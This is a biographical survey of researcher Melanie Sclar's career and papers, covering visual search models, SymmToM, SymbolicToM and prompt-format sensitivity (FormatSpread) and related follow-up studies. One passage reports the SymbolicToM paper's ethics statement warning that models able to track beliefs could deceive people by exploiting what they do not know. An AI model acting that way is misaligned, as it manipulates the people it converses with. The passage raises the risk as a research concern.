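# Melanie Sclar: career and research, from Buenos Aires to the University of Washington

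## Education, industry work and doctorate

Melanie Sclar is an Argentine computer scientist who studies how well language models, the programs behind chatbots, can reason. She earned her first degree at the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA), worked for a little over three years as a machine learning engineer, and began a doctorate at the University of Washington in Seattle in September 2021. One of her two most cited papers measures how much a model's score varies when only the punctuation and layout of a question change. The other, "Faith and Fate", is about problems that take many steps. According to Sclar's CV, whose newest entries date from autumn 2025, the first has more than 500 citations and the second more than 600. She also works on theory of mind, roughly the ability to keep track of what other people believe.

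Most of the information below about her jobs comes from that CV and her home page. Contest reports, a university bulletin and patent data confirm much of it. Apart from one patent, little besides her own account supports the engineering jobs between 2018 and 2021.

### Buenos Aires

Sclar came to computing through mathematics contests. Her CV lists a bronze medal at the Ibero-American youth competition in 2008, silver at the South American olympiad in 2010, and in 2011 both the Argentine national title and a bronze at the Ibero-American olympiad. *Conectados* (2015), the bulletin of the UBA Departamento de Computación, lists the same medals for the last three contests. This may not be independent confirmation, because the medals appear in a short profile beside an interview with her and the information may well have come from her.

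She studied computing and mathematics together at UBA. In 2017 she finished her *licenciatura*, a six-year degree that combines a bachelor's and a master's, with an average of 9.42 out of 10 and a thesis on how people move their eyes when they search a scene. She also taught for most of that time, as an assistant on the algorithms courses and as a coach for mathematics olympiads.

In May 2015, Sclar competed for UBA in the world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Morocco, where teams of three students had five hours to solve a set of problems by writing programs. Her teammates were Lucas Tavolaro Ortiz and Ariel Zylber. The three had trained together since 2012, and Agustín Gutiérrez coached them. In her interview with the Departamento de Computación, Sclar said the team had fixed roles: Tavolaro Ortiz programmed, Zylber programmed and solved problems, and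 she worked out the mathematics with pencil and paper. Zylber added that Sclar also followed what the other two typed in case they made mistakes.

Their first final, in 2014, had gone badly. They had hoped to solve two or three problems, but they solved one and grew nervous, and Sclar had a fever of 39 degrees. In 2015 they solved eight of the thirteen problems. They were the first team to solve problem F, which was to find the fewest key presses needed to type a message on an awkward keypad. They solved it in 28 minutes, won a special prize and led the table for about half an hour. Sclar called the result partly luck. The team had practised the right algorithm, and the hard part was seeing how to apply it.

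Other records agree with the bulletin. Kurtz (2015), reporting for *Communications of the ACM*, names UBA as the champion of the Latin America region, a title given to the region's best team. UBA did not win a medal, as those went to the top twelve teams in the world. *LATAM Champions at ICPC World Finals*, a list of the region's winners since 1997, also has UBA for 2015, with eight problems solved. It gives UBA an official place of 15 and a contest rank of 18, and the contest rank matches the bulletin's 18th out of 128. The title was UBA's first in the region since 2011, according to the same list.

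Sclar kept using the contest as teaching material. Her slides for *Resolver problemas*, a 2017 Departamento de Computación talk at the university, move from a puzzle about cooking three burgers as quickly as possible on a griddle that holds two to the keypad problem. The slides also advertise a free Saturday programming workshop at the Universidad Nacional de San Martín, running since September 2016. This fits her CV, which describes weekly classes there for underrepresented students until 2018.

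### Facebook and the video patents

Sclar was a software engineering intern at Facebook from January to April in both 2015 and 2016. The bulletin of November 2015 mentions the first internship and her plans for the second. By her account, in 2015 she built recommendation algorithms for the Feed that used trending topics and sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative. In 2016 she worked on video stabilization, which removes camera shake, and that work led to two patents.

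Sclar, Puntambekar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Network To Optimize Video Stabilization Parameters*, explain why a social network would want to stabilize videos. A steady video is nicer to watch and takes less storage and bandwidth, because compression exploits the similarity between consecutive frames. But stabilizing every upload takes computing time, and faulty stabilization makes a good video worse. The inventors therefore propose two passes. The first analyses the movement in the video, and the second corrects it only if the analysis suggests that doing so is worthwhile.

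A shaky camera is hard to tell from a moving subject. A compressed video file already contains motion vectors, which record how small blocks of the picture shift between frames. The inventors use statistics already in the file to sort these blocks into foreground and background, which avoids the heavy computation of estimating the motion again. They then check only the background vectors. If these flip back and forth at high speed, the camera was probably shaking, but if they drift smoothly in one direction, the viewer will probably accept the movement as it is.

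Their other idea is a way to choose settings. For each training video, the system computes a "fingerprint", a compact record of properties such as the number of scene changes and the distribution of foreground and background blocks. It then tries several stabilization settings on the video and keeps the best. A neural network learns to predict the best settings from the fingerprint, so the system can propose settings for a new video without testing several first.

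Facebook filed this application on 30 December 2016, some months after the internship ended. Patent Leaderboard's *Melanie Sclar*, a table built from US patent data, lists the foreground-detection patent (number 10,506,248) as granted on 10 December 2019 and the neural-network patent (10,582,211) as granted on 3 March 2020. Both patents name Sclar and the same three co-inventors, Amit Puntambekar, Michael Coward and Wurzel Parsons-Keir. The table counts both under Meta, Facebook's parent company, though Sclar writes on her home page that she "was granted" them.

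### Engineering with text, 2018 to 2021

After her degree, Sclar joined BrightSector Algorithms, where she led a team of five from January 2018 to October 2019. Its client was Mercado Libre, the largest e-commerce company in Latin America. According to Sclar's CV, the team built models that extract product attributes from listing text, classifiers that categorize items, and clustering methods to consolidate more than 200 million listings. She calls the post Lead Machine Learning Engineer on her CV and Lead Data Scientist on her home page, but describes the work consistently in both.

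In November 2019 she moved to ASAPP, which makes customer service software, and stayed until April 2021. She built a system that reads a support conversation and suggests the next message. A neural network encodes the text, and a method based on decision trees ranks the candidate replies. Clients could approve and add new replies without anyone having to retrain the model. Sclar credits the system with a 15% rise in click-through rate in the company's core product, though no outside measurement confirms that figure.

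The patent from this period is "Processing clusters with mathematical models for message suggestion" (number 11,985,102). Patent Leaderboard gives its grant date as 14 May 2024, three years after Sclar left ASAPP. ASAPP's own list, *Patents*, includes the same number. Sclar's CV names William Wolf as the first inventor and her as the second.

### Carnegie Mellon, Washington and Meta

Sclar's move into research began with an internship at Carnegie Mellon University from April to August 2021, where Yonatan Bisk and Graham Neubig supervised her. The three wrote the resulting paper about a simulated world in which artificial agents need to reason about what other agents know. It appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

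Sclar began her doctorate the month after her internship ended. Her advisers are Yejin Choi and Yulia Tsvetkov, and TsvetShop, the website of Tsvetkov's research group, lists Choi as her co-adviser. Both advisers co-authored the prompt-format paper and the 2023 paper on SymbolicToM, a method for tracking what the characters in a story believe. On her home page, Sclar describes her topic as reasoning, "with a dual focus" on developing better algorithms for it and understanding more clearly where current models fall short. Her industry jobs had been almost entirely about developing better algorithms.

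From September 2023 to September 2025 she was also a visiting researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, where she worked with Asli Celikyilmaz. Her CV lists three results from those two years: methods for testing theory of mind and generating data for it, models of personal preference, and further training to improve theory of mind in language models. The first of these became ExploreToM, a program that writes difficult stories about characters' beliefs. Her supervisors Tsvetkov, Bisk, Choi and Celikyilmaz co-wrote the ExploreToM paper with her.

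Sclar lists no post at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, but she has written with researchers who work there. The May 2026 paper *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives her only affiliation as the University of Washington, and lists her co-authors Teng Xiao and Faeze Brahman at AI2 and Pang Wei Koh at both. AI2 is separate from the university's computer science department, which has a similar name, the Paul G. Allen School.

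### Work in larger teams

Besides leading studies on prompts and theory of mind, Sclar has contributed to several projects on how models write and how developers train them.

The earliest is Referee (2022), which has five authors, with Sclar first and both her advisers among the others. The method learns to shorten sentences without human-written summaries as examples. It uses symbolic knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from text that another has produced, and gives the user closer control over the output.

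Developers turn a base model, which has had only its first training on text, into a polite assistant by training it further. "The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" (2024) explores how much of that change a few examples in the prompt can bring about without further training. Bill Yuchen Lin led the paper, and Sclar was the fifth author.

"AI as Humanity's Salieri" (2025), with Ximing Lu as first author and Sclar as second, proposed a measure of the creativity of a model's writing. The method searches the web for stretches of the text, on the reasoning that a text is less original if it can be pieced together from existing pages.

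PrefPalette (2025), on which Sclar is again second author, came out of her time at Meta. It predicts which of several answers a person would prefer and explains the preference through underlying attributes that are unlabelled in the data, so Sclar describes such models as interpretable.

EvoLM is the most recent paper, and Sclar is seventh of its eleven authors. It trains a single model both to answer questions and to write the marking criteria for each answer. Criteria count as good if they help a small, fixed judge model score the trained model's recent answers above its older ones. The method therefore needs neither human ratings nor a stronger model as a teacher. Li and colleagues report an average of 69.3% over twelve benchmarks for a model with eight billion parameters, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria instead.

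### Awards

Sclar's paper SymbolicToM received an Outstanding Paper Award in 2023 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, according to TsvetShop and Meta AI's staff profile of her. The paper that grew out of her thesis on visual search won the NVIDIA Diversity in AI Best Paper Award at a workshop in 2020, according to Sclar herself.

Conferences also select some accepted papers for a longer talk or a mark of distinction, separately from prizes. "Faith and Fate" was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS in 2023. In 2025, the Salieri paper was an oral presentation at ICLR and PrefPalette was one at COLM. The visual search paper was an oral presentation at its workshop.

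Sclar took first place in 2017 and second in 2018 in a machine learning competition run by UBA's computing school. She says more than 150 teams entered in 2017. Scholarships from the national government and the city of Buenos Aires helped pay for her studies. The city gave its scholarship to its top 25 students.

### Current position

Sclar was still at the University of Washington according to the latest dated evidence. Her CV of late 2025 lists her as a PhD candidate and gives her dissertation title as *Structure-Guided Approaches for Robust Language Model Reasoning*, with no completion date. EvoLM lists her at the university in May 2026. Meta AI still lists her as a visiting researcher, but her CV gives September 2025 as the end of that post, so the profile is probably out of date. None of these sources reports a finished doctorate or a new employer.

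### Four terms and a story

Her research relies on a few basic terms. A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next from a large body of text, which enables it to answer questions and write. A prompt is the text given to the model, including instructions, examples and the question. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare models. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know or want, even when their beliefs are false. Researchers usually test it with a short story. For example, Anne puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Bob moves them to a bag while she is away. Anne will look in the drawer when she returns, because she did not see the move. Someone who answers "the bag" has given the keys' actual location instead of where Anne thinks they are. Anne's belief about where the keys are is a first-order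 belief. Bob's belief about what Anne thinks is a second-order belief, which can also be false. If Anne watched through the window without Bob noticing, she knows the keys are in the bag, but Bob still expects her to look in the drawer.

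## Models compared with people, simple rules and other models

In three of her studies, Sclar and her co-authors built models and compared them with human eye movements in 2020, hand-written rules in 2022, and language models working without help in 2023.

### Where people look when they search

Sclar's eye-movement work began as a degree thesis, *Análisis y predicción de la búsqueda visual humana* (2017), which set out to predict the path of a person's gaze during a search for an object in an ordinary scene. Human vision is sharp only in a small central patch, so someone looking for a cup makes several quick eye movements (saccades) a second, with a brief pause (a fixation) after each one. Existing software could produce a saliency map, which predicts the regions of a picture that draw the eye. Sclar added expectations about where things are usually kept (a cup is more likely to be on a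 table than on the ceiling) and a rule for updating after each fixation. Starting the search from a map that included those expectations improved the predictions by up to 40% over a saliency map alone.

In *Modeling human visual search* (2020), Sclar, Bujia and colleagues kept the updating rule but took the starting map from saliency software. They tested the model on 57 people searching 134 black-and-white photographs of indoor scenes. Each person saw the target object for three seconds, looked at a dot some distance from where the target would appear, and then searched the photograph. A trial ended when the gaze reached the target or after 2, 4, 8 or 12 saccades, a limit the participants did not know.

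The model adapts the Ideal Bayesian Searcher, which Najemnik and Geisler published in 2005 and tested only on artificial images. It lays a grid of 32 by 24 cells over the picture and gives each cell a probability of containing the target. After *T* fixations, the probability for cell *i* is

$$p_i(T) \propto \text{prior}(i) \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(d_{it}^{2}\, W_{it}\right)$$

The prior is the cell's average saliency, *W* is the evidence from fixation *t* that the cell matches the target, and *d* measures how well the eye can see the cell from its current position. The model then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

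If the gaze lands on a shelf with no cup on it, the clear view shows that the cup is probably not there, so the shelf's probability drops sharply and the rest of the room becomes more likely. The model therefore needs no separate rule against returning to places it has already checked. To choose its next fixation, it calculates which cell would give it the best chance of locating the target correctly afterwards. This may not be the cell most likely to contain the target, because looking at a spot between two candidates can reveal more than looking at either of them.

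Real rooms also contain objects that can be mistaken for the target, such as a jar that looks like a cup from the corner of the eye. Sclar and her co-authors therefore raised the evidence for cells that resemble the target, and gave this resemblance more weight where visibility is poor.

In *Modeling Human Visual Search in Natural Scenes* (2022), a revised journal version, Bujia, Sclar and colleagues report that saliency maps alone reached about 90% of human performance in predicting the first two fixations, then fell to chance. The full model agreed with a given person on 65% of trials, meaning that both found the target or both missed it within the same number of saccades. Two people also agreed on 65% of trials, while a searcher that simply visited the most salient spots in turn agreed with a person on 55%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the model's path and a person's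 was 0.83, the same as between two people's paths.

These measures do not separate good models from mediocre ones very well. The saliency-only searcher still scored 0.78 on path similarity. A "greedy" searcher, which looks wherever it is most likely to find the target on the next fixation, scored 0.83 and agreed with people on 62% of trials. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people plan their glances to gain information rather than simply checking the most likely place. Sclar (2020), in a talk also titled *Modeling human visual search*, concluded that the planning models had done better than those that do not plan. The journal version makes the weaker claim that the greedy searcher's results were similar. One measure did favour the fuller model. People follow similar paths on some pictures but not on others, and the best Bayesian variant reproduced this difference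 moderately well (a correlation of 0.48), while the greedy searcher hardly did (0.09).

The model also does not recognize objects. It draws its evidence at random from a distribution with a higher average in the cell that contains the target, so it simulates how a searcher might use visual information. It follows a single path through each picture, whereas people take different paths. In her talk, Sclar showed a kitchen scene in which half the participants searching for a cup looked first on a table and the other half on a counter.

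After each trial, the participants had also marked where they thought the target was and how sure they were. Bujia, Ruarte and colleagues, including Sclar, analysed those answers in *Uncertainty during visual search* (2025). They found that a related model could predict the guesses as well as the eye movements, and that its internal probability maps were somewhat related to how unsure people felt.

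### Agents that need to know what others know

Sclar's internship at Carnegie Mellon led to a different kind of test, in which programs have to act on what others know. Earlier tests of theory of mind in machines mostly gave the program a fixed role as a speaker, a listener, or an observer that predicted what would happen in a scene. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) argue that roles in human conversation are rarely fixed like this. In their simulated world, SymmToM, every agent can see, hear, speak and move, and any two agents in the same situation have the same choices.

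The world is a square grid with three or four agents and a fixed number of pieces of information. Each agent starts knowing some of the pieces. On every turn it can move one cell and say one piece it knows. Agents see the whole grid but hear only what their immediate neighbours say. An agent can therefore see two others standing together on the far side and guess that they exchanged something, without knowing what.

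An agent earns a reward for each new piece of information it hears and for each listener who learns something from it. It earns a much larger reward for returning to its own "recharge base" once it knows everything. With three agents and six pieces, the base is worth twelve times as much as one new piece. Returning also erases everything the agent has learned from others, so there is always more to collect, and agents need to keep track of who has forgotten what.

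The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring reward. The simplest learner, MADDPG, had no memory of earlier turns, and a second version added a general-purpose memory. Three other versions kept a table of which agent knows which piece of information, and differed in how they treated conversations they could not hear. The conservative version ignored them. The greedy version assumed that each speaker had said whatever would bring the most immediate reward, and the last version estimated probabilities with a neural network.

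For comparison, an "oracle" learner received the true table of who knew what. Under the very simple hand-written rules, each agent goes to the centre and recites the pieces it knows in rotation until it has heard every piece, then visits its base and returns to the centre.

The table gives the average reward per agent in the twelve settings tested, taking the best learner of each kind.

| Agents | Grid width | Pieces | Best learner without a table | Best learner with a table | Oracle | Hand-written rules |
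|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 26 | 48 | 53 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 34 | 41 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 42 | 52 | 56 | 37 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 33 | 61 | 40 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 41 | 71 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 34 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 22 | 31 | 47 | 74 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 26 | 32 | 74 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 34 | 55 | 59 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 17 | 28 | 33 | 86 |
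| 4 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 33 | 99 |

Learners that kept a table of what others knew did better in ten of the twelve settings. On average, the best learner with a table earned 42% more than the one with general-purpose memory.

According to Sclar's CV, the learners reached less than 50% of the performance of simple rules. The best learner fell below that level in six of the twelve settings. In three others it beat the rules, though by margins small compared with the variation between runs. In total across the twelve settings, the best learners earned a little over half of what the rules earned.

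The results are weaker evidence about theory of mind than the size of the gap suggests. The rules beat even the oracle in nine settings, although the oracle never had to guess what anyone knew. Much of the learners' trouble must therefore lie in learning where to go and what to say. The rules use no model of other agents. An agent following them checks only whether its own collection is complete, and the scheme works because all the other agents follow it too. Agents can therefore earn a high reward in SymmToM without theory of mind, at least when they share a convention.

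The researchers also staged situations in which only one course of action was right. One required second-order reasoning, and trained agents passed it about 75% of the time, compared with at most 33% for untrained ones. But the learner with neither memory nor table scored 74%, so passing is poor evidence that an agent represents anyone's beliefs. Failures are also hard to interpret, since on the small grid the oracle failed every trial of a test of whether an agent remembers what it has heard. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* warns that several of these tests hold the other agents still, which may make them look not worth approaching.

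The researchers did not test people in SymmToM, and they describe it as a starting point for further work. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) includes it among the most interesting approaches to the subject.

### Keeping a record of beliefs for a language model

For her next study, Sclar moved from grids to written stories. Sap, LeBras and colleagues had found in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, struggled with ToMi, a benchmark of short stories in which someone moves an object to another container. A computer generates the stories from six kinds of sentence, such as one describing a person entering a room. The questions cover first-order and second-order beliefs, both true and false, as well as where the object really is and where it was at the beginning.

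*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents SymbolicToM, a program that records beliefs outside the language model, instead of training a model to do better. It stores them in graphs, where each link represents a simple fact such as "the keys are in the drawer". One graph describes the real state of the world. Each character also has a graph of their own beliefs and a graph of what they think each other character believes.

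The program reads the story one sentence at a time. A language model first restates the action as its result, so that "Bob moves the keys to the bag" becomes "the keys are in the bag", and other software turns this into a link. The program then looks for witnesses, meaning characters connected to the new fact by a chain of links in the real-world graph. In these stories, that usually means characters in the same room. Next, a model that detects contradictions finds the links that are no longer true, and the program removes them. A graph about what Bob thinks Anne believes changes only if both Bob and Anne are witnesses. When someone enters a room, the program also adds what that person can now see.

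The story of Anne's keys from the previous section shows how this works for the question "Where does Bob think Anne will look for the keys?"

1. Anne puts the keys in the drawer while Bob is in the room. Both are witnesses, so every graph now places the keys in the drawer.
2. Anne leaves, and the program removes her link to the room.
3. Bob moves the keys to the bag. He is the only witness, so the program updates the real-world graph and Bob's own graph. The graph of what Bob thinks Anne believes still has the keys in the drawer.
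4. The question names Bob and then Anne, so the program selects that last graph. It also takes the people out of the question, which becomes "Where are the keys?"
5. The language model receives the shorter question and only those sentences of the story that support the selected graph. The sentence about the bag is missing, so the model should answer "the drawer".

The researchers tested nine language models with and without the program, after correcting some faults in ToMi. Some stories never made clear which room a container was in, so readers had to guess. In a check with 20 people, 80% gave the benchmark's official answer when the story was about a hat and a box, but only 20% did when it was about an apple and a pantry. Most readers probably assumed that the pantry was in the kitchen. The researchers added sentences saying where each container was, and corrected some wrong answers.

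They also wrote three new sets of stories using the same kinds of sentences. One set has two episodes in different rooms, another has three active characters, and the third has an object that moves between four containers. In the table, the number before each arrow is the percentage correct for the model alone, and the number after it is the percentage with SymbolicToM. The ToMi column covers only second-order false beliefs.

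| Model | ToMi | Two rooms | Three characters | Four containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64 → 89 | 58 → 100 | 62 → 100 | 97 → 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 → 87 | 1 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 48 → 99 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 26 → 90 | 20 → 92 | 25 → 91 | 39 → 90 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 26 → 89 | 37 → 84 | 39 → 81 | 57 → 73 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77 → 62 | 26 → 78 | 36 → 84 | 37 → 84 |
| LLaMA-7B | 41 → 72 | 17 → 99 | 17 → 92 | 17 → 88 |
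| Flan-T5-XXL | 39 → 90 | 69 → 93 | 59 → 100 | 52 → 100 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 56 → 78 | 86 → 76 | 51 → 96 | 68 → 100 |
| Macaw-3B | 17 → 84 | 8 → 89 | 12 → 71 | 30 → 70 |
| Curie, fine-tuned on ToMi | 100 | 51 | 68 | 32 |
| Textual Time Travel, trained on ToMi | 88 | 49 | 65 | 78 |

The clearest comparison is between two uses of GPT-3 Curie, one fine-tuned on 6,000 ToMi examples and the other combined with SymbolicToM. Fine-tuning raised the model's average over all question types to 98.5%, compared with 80% with SymbolicToM, but SymbolicToM did better on all three sets of new stories. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned the patterns of ToMi's stories more than how to follow beliefs. Textual Time Travel, a network designed for this kind of task, also lost accuracy on the new stories.

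Some of the gains need qualification. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on two of the new sets because it often responded that the story did not give enough information. LLaMA-13B got worse on second-order false beliefs in ToMi, apparently because the program's last step cut too much from the story. It scored 96% without that step. Flan-T5-XXL fell from 63% to 13% on questions about where the object really was. Sclar and colleagues found that it tended to name a room when the shortened story mentioned only one container.

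Every method did worse when the sentences were reworded. Textual Time Travel lost 54 points on average, and the fine-tuned Curie lost 40 on false-belief questions. SymbolicToM did worse because unfamiliar wording led its components to add wrong links or keep outdated ones. It still gave the language models a large advantage on questions about beliefs.

The program, rather than the language model, does the belief tracking in the hardest part of the task. It decides who saw what and which beliefs the question is about, and the question the model finally answers no longer mentions what anyone thinks. Language models also help build the graphs by working out the result of each action, but that doesn't require theory of mind either. The paper compares models with and without the graphs, but it does not report how well the program would do if it read the answer straight from the selected graph,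 which would have shown how much the final model contributes.

The researchers said they wanted to combine neural models with traditional symbolic algorithms because they doubted that larger models alone would acquire theory of mind. The experiments support the combination as a way to answer such questions. They do not show that the language model itself has gained an ability, since it performs as before without the graphs. They also do not test whether larger models alone would acquire theory of mind, and GPT-4 on its own was already far better than GPT-3 on several of these questions.

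The method also relies on assumptions that suit ToMi, namely that events appear in chronological order and that everyone in a place witnesses what happens there. The second assumption fails over larger distances. In the paper's example, Anne may be in the USA without seeing everything that happens there. A secret witness would also be a problem. If Anne watches through the window without Bob noticing, the program should update her beliefs but not Bob's idea of them. It has only one list of witnesses for each event, so adding Anne would change both.

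In the paper's ethics statement, Sclar and colleagues write that agents with such abilities, in conversation with people whose interests differ from their own, could learn to deceive those people by exploiting what they predict the people do not know. Sclar and colleagues considered the systems of 2023 far from capable of this, but thought researchers should take the risk into account when designing experiments.

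## Controlled tests of prompt format and multi-step reasoning

Sclar's two most cited papers, on prompt layout and multi-step problems, each test existing language models by varying one property of the task, rather than offering a new reasoning method.

### Two prompts with the same words

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, asked how much a model's score depends on punctuation, spacing, capitals and labels. One of their tasks gives the model a short passage and asks whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Here are two layouts for it:

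```
passage:[text]
answer:[text]
```

```
passage [text]
answer [text]
```

In one task, accuracy was 4.3% with colons in the prompt and 82.6% without them. In another, relabelling two sentences from I and II to A and B raised accuracy from 36.0% to 61.4%. In a third, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%. Researchers at the time usually chose one layout and rarely reported it, because they assumed it made little difference.

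To test this, the researchers needed many formats that clearly meant the same thing, so they wrote a small grammar, a set of rules for building formats out of parts. The basic part is a field, with a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields with a line break, a comma or some other string, and number list items as (A), [1], ii) and so on. Two formats count as equivalent if they are built with the same rules and their descriptors use the same words, even if their separators, joining strings, capitalization and numbering differ. If the answer options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match, so the prompt still makes sense.

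The performance spread is the gap between the best and the worst score on one task. For formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a dataset $D$ and a measure $m$ such as accuracy, it is

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Running every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the researchers' program, FormatSpread, treats the search as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler with a fixed number of coins tries to find the slot machine ("one-armed bandit") that pays best. Here each format is a machine, and playing a coin means testing that format on a small batch of questions. The program keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy, $\text{Beta}(\alpha + S,\ \beta + N - S)$, where $S$ is the number of correct answers out of $N$ so far, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ encode a first guess based on the task's original format.

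The program uses Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws one random value from each format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch. A format with few tests has a wide distribution, so it still gets an occasional turn, but one with a long poor record almost never does. After half the budget, the program starts looking for the worst format instead, keeping the counts it already has. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, its estimate came within one point of the true spread, compared with within four points when the answers were divided equally among the formats.

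### How large the spreads were

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 were other classification tasks. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

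The paper's best-known figure is a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In a wider search over 320 formats, a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 varied less, with a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

Sensitivity to format persisted with a larger model, with five worked examples in the prompt instead of one, and with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). With five examples, the largest LLaMA-2's accuracy still varied by about 31 points or more across formats on a quarter of the tasks. No format was universally good. If one format beat another on one model, the same order held on a second model in at most 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Small changes to a format did not steadily improve accuracy either. When the researchers made two single changes in a row, accuracy moved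 in the same direction both times about a third of the time, which is what a random order would produce.

This matters most when someone compares two models. The following scores are invented:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 60% | 60–72% |
| Model B | 66% | 68% | 66–68% |

One prompt format could put model A ahead by six points while another puts model B ahead by eight. In the real data, when one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least two points, switching formats gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher would not have detected the problem with an ordinary significance test.

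Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats instead of a single score. The advice is for people who compare models or claim that a model has a general ability (the paper's example is theory of mind). Someone building a product can reasonably pick one format that works and keep it.

### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Some of this variation comes from how answers are scored. Researchers have since made a good case that scoring accounts for a large share of it, but they have also found format effects that scoring probably does not explain.

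The 2023 paper already had evidence on this point. Its main results use probability ranking, which counts an answer as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the other valid options. Exact prefix matching is stricter and requires the model's output to begin with the right answer. Under this rule, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, partly because some formats led models to write something that was not a valid option. The stereotype task is again one of the examples, but here the colons help, with accuracy of 61.2% with them and 33.2% without.

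Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that prompt sensitivity comes largely from rigid scoring. They tested seven newer models with twelve prompt templates that varied in wording, answer labels and layout, and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With this scoring, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, fell from 28 points to half a point. For four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

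This objection applies to probability ranking too. For multiple-choice questions, the older scoring method that Hua and colleagues replaced also compared the options' probabilities. But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. When people marked a sample of the answers as right or wrong, all twelve templates led to the same verdict on 73% of questions, but on only 52% in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

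*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how a scoring program can produce a large gap in accuracy between formats. Mehta asked four models the same questions in five formats, one of which required the answer as JSON, a structured data format. Microsoft's Phi-4 usually wrapped its JSON in extra formatting marks, against instructions, and the scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers. Phi-4's accuracy in that format was 0.7%. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst formats was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. However, these formats require different kinds of output, so they differ from each other more than FormatSpread's did.

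In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues present stronger evidence that the problem persists. They changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. This moved the scores of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters by 18 to 29 points on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. A suitable character could put any of the three in first place. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 was no steadier than the 8-billion-parameter version, which agrees with the 2023 finding on model size.

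GPT-4o had the largest gap, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". This gap overstates how erratic the model was, because its mean over the 30 characters was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Some of the losses may again come from how answers in an unexpected form were marked. But Su and colleagues also examined a model's attention and found that good separators directed more of it to the relevant parts of the examples, which marking cannot explain.

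*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ten small models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, and also found no tendency for the larger ones to be steadier across prompts. This comparison left out the prompts that changed the format.

The strongest models in these studies look much steadier. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three sets of instructions. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each varied by about 0.2 points across them. However, Ku changed the instructions, not the punctuation, and scores near 98% leave little room for variation.

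In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that requiring answers in a particular format harms the performance of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but has little or no effect on most recent closed models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) replies that the questions were too easy for the closed models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on hard competition mathematics. The same doubt applies to Ku's result. None of these studies tests FormatSpread's own formats on a leading 2026 model, so it is unclear how much punctuation alone still affects such a model.

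### Problems that take more steps

*Faith and Fate* (NeurIPS 2023), by Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu, Melanie Sclar and thirteen others, kept the type of problem the same and increased its length. A note marks the first three authors as "first co-authors", so they contributed equally, although Sclar's CV lists her first. The acknowledgements thank Agustín Santiago Gutiérrez for discussions, probably the same Gutiérrez who had coached Sclar's programming team in Buenos Aires.

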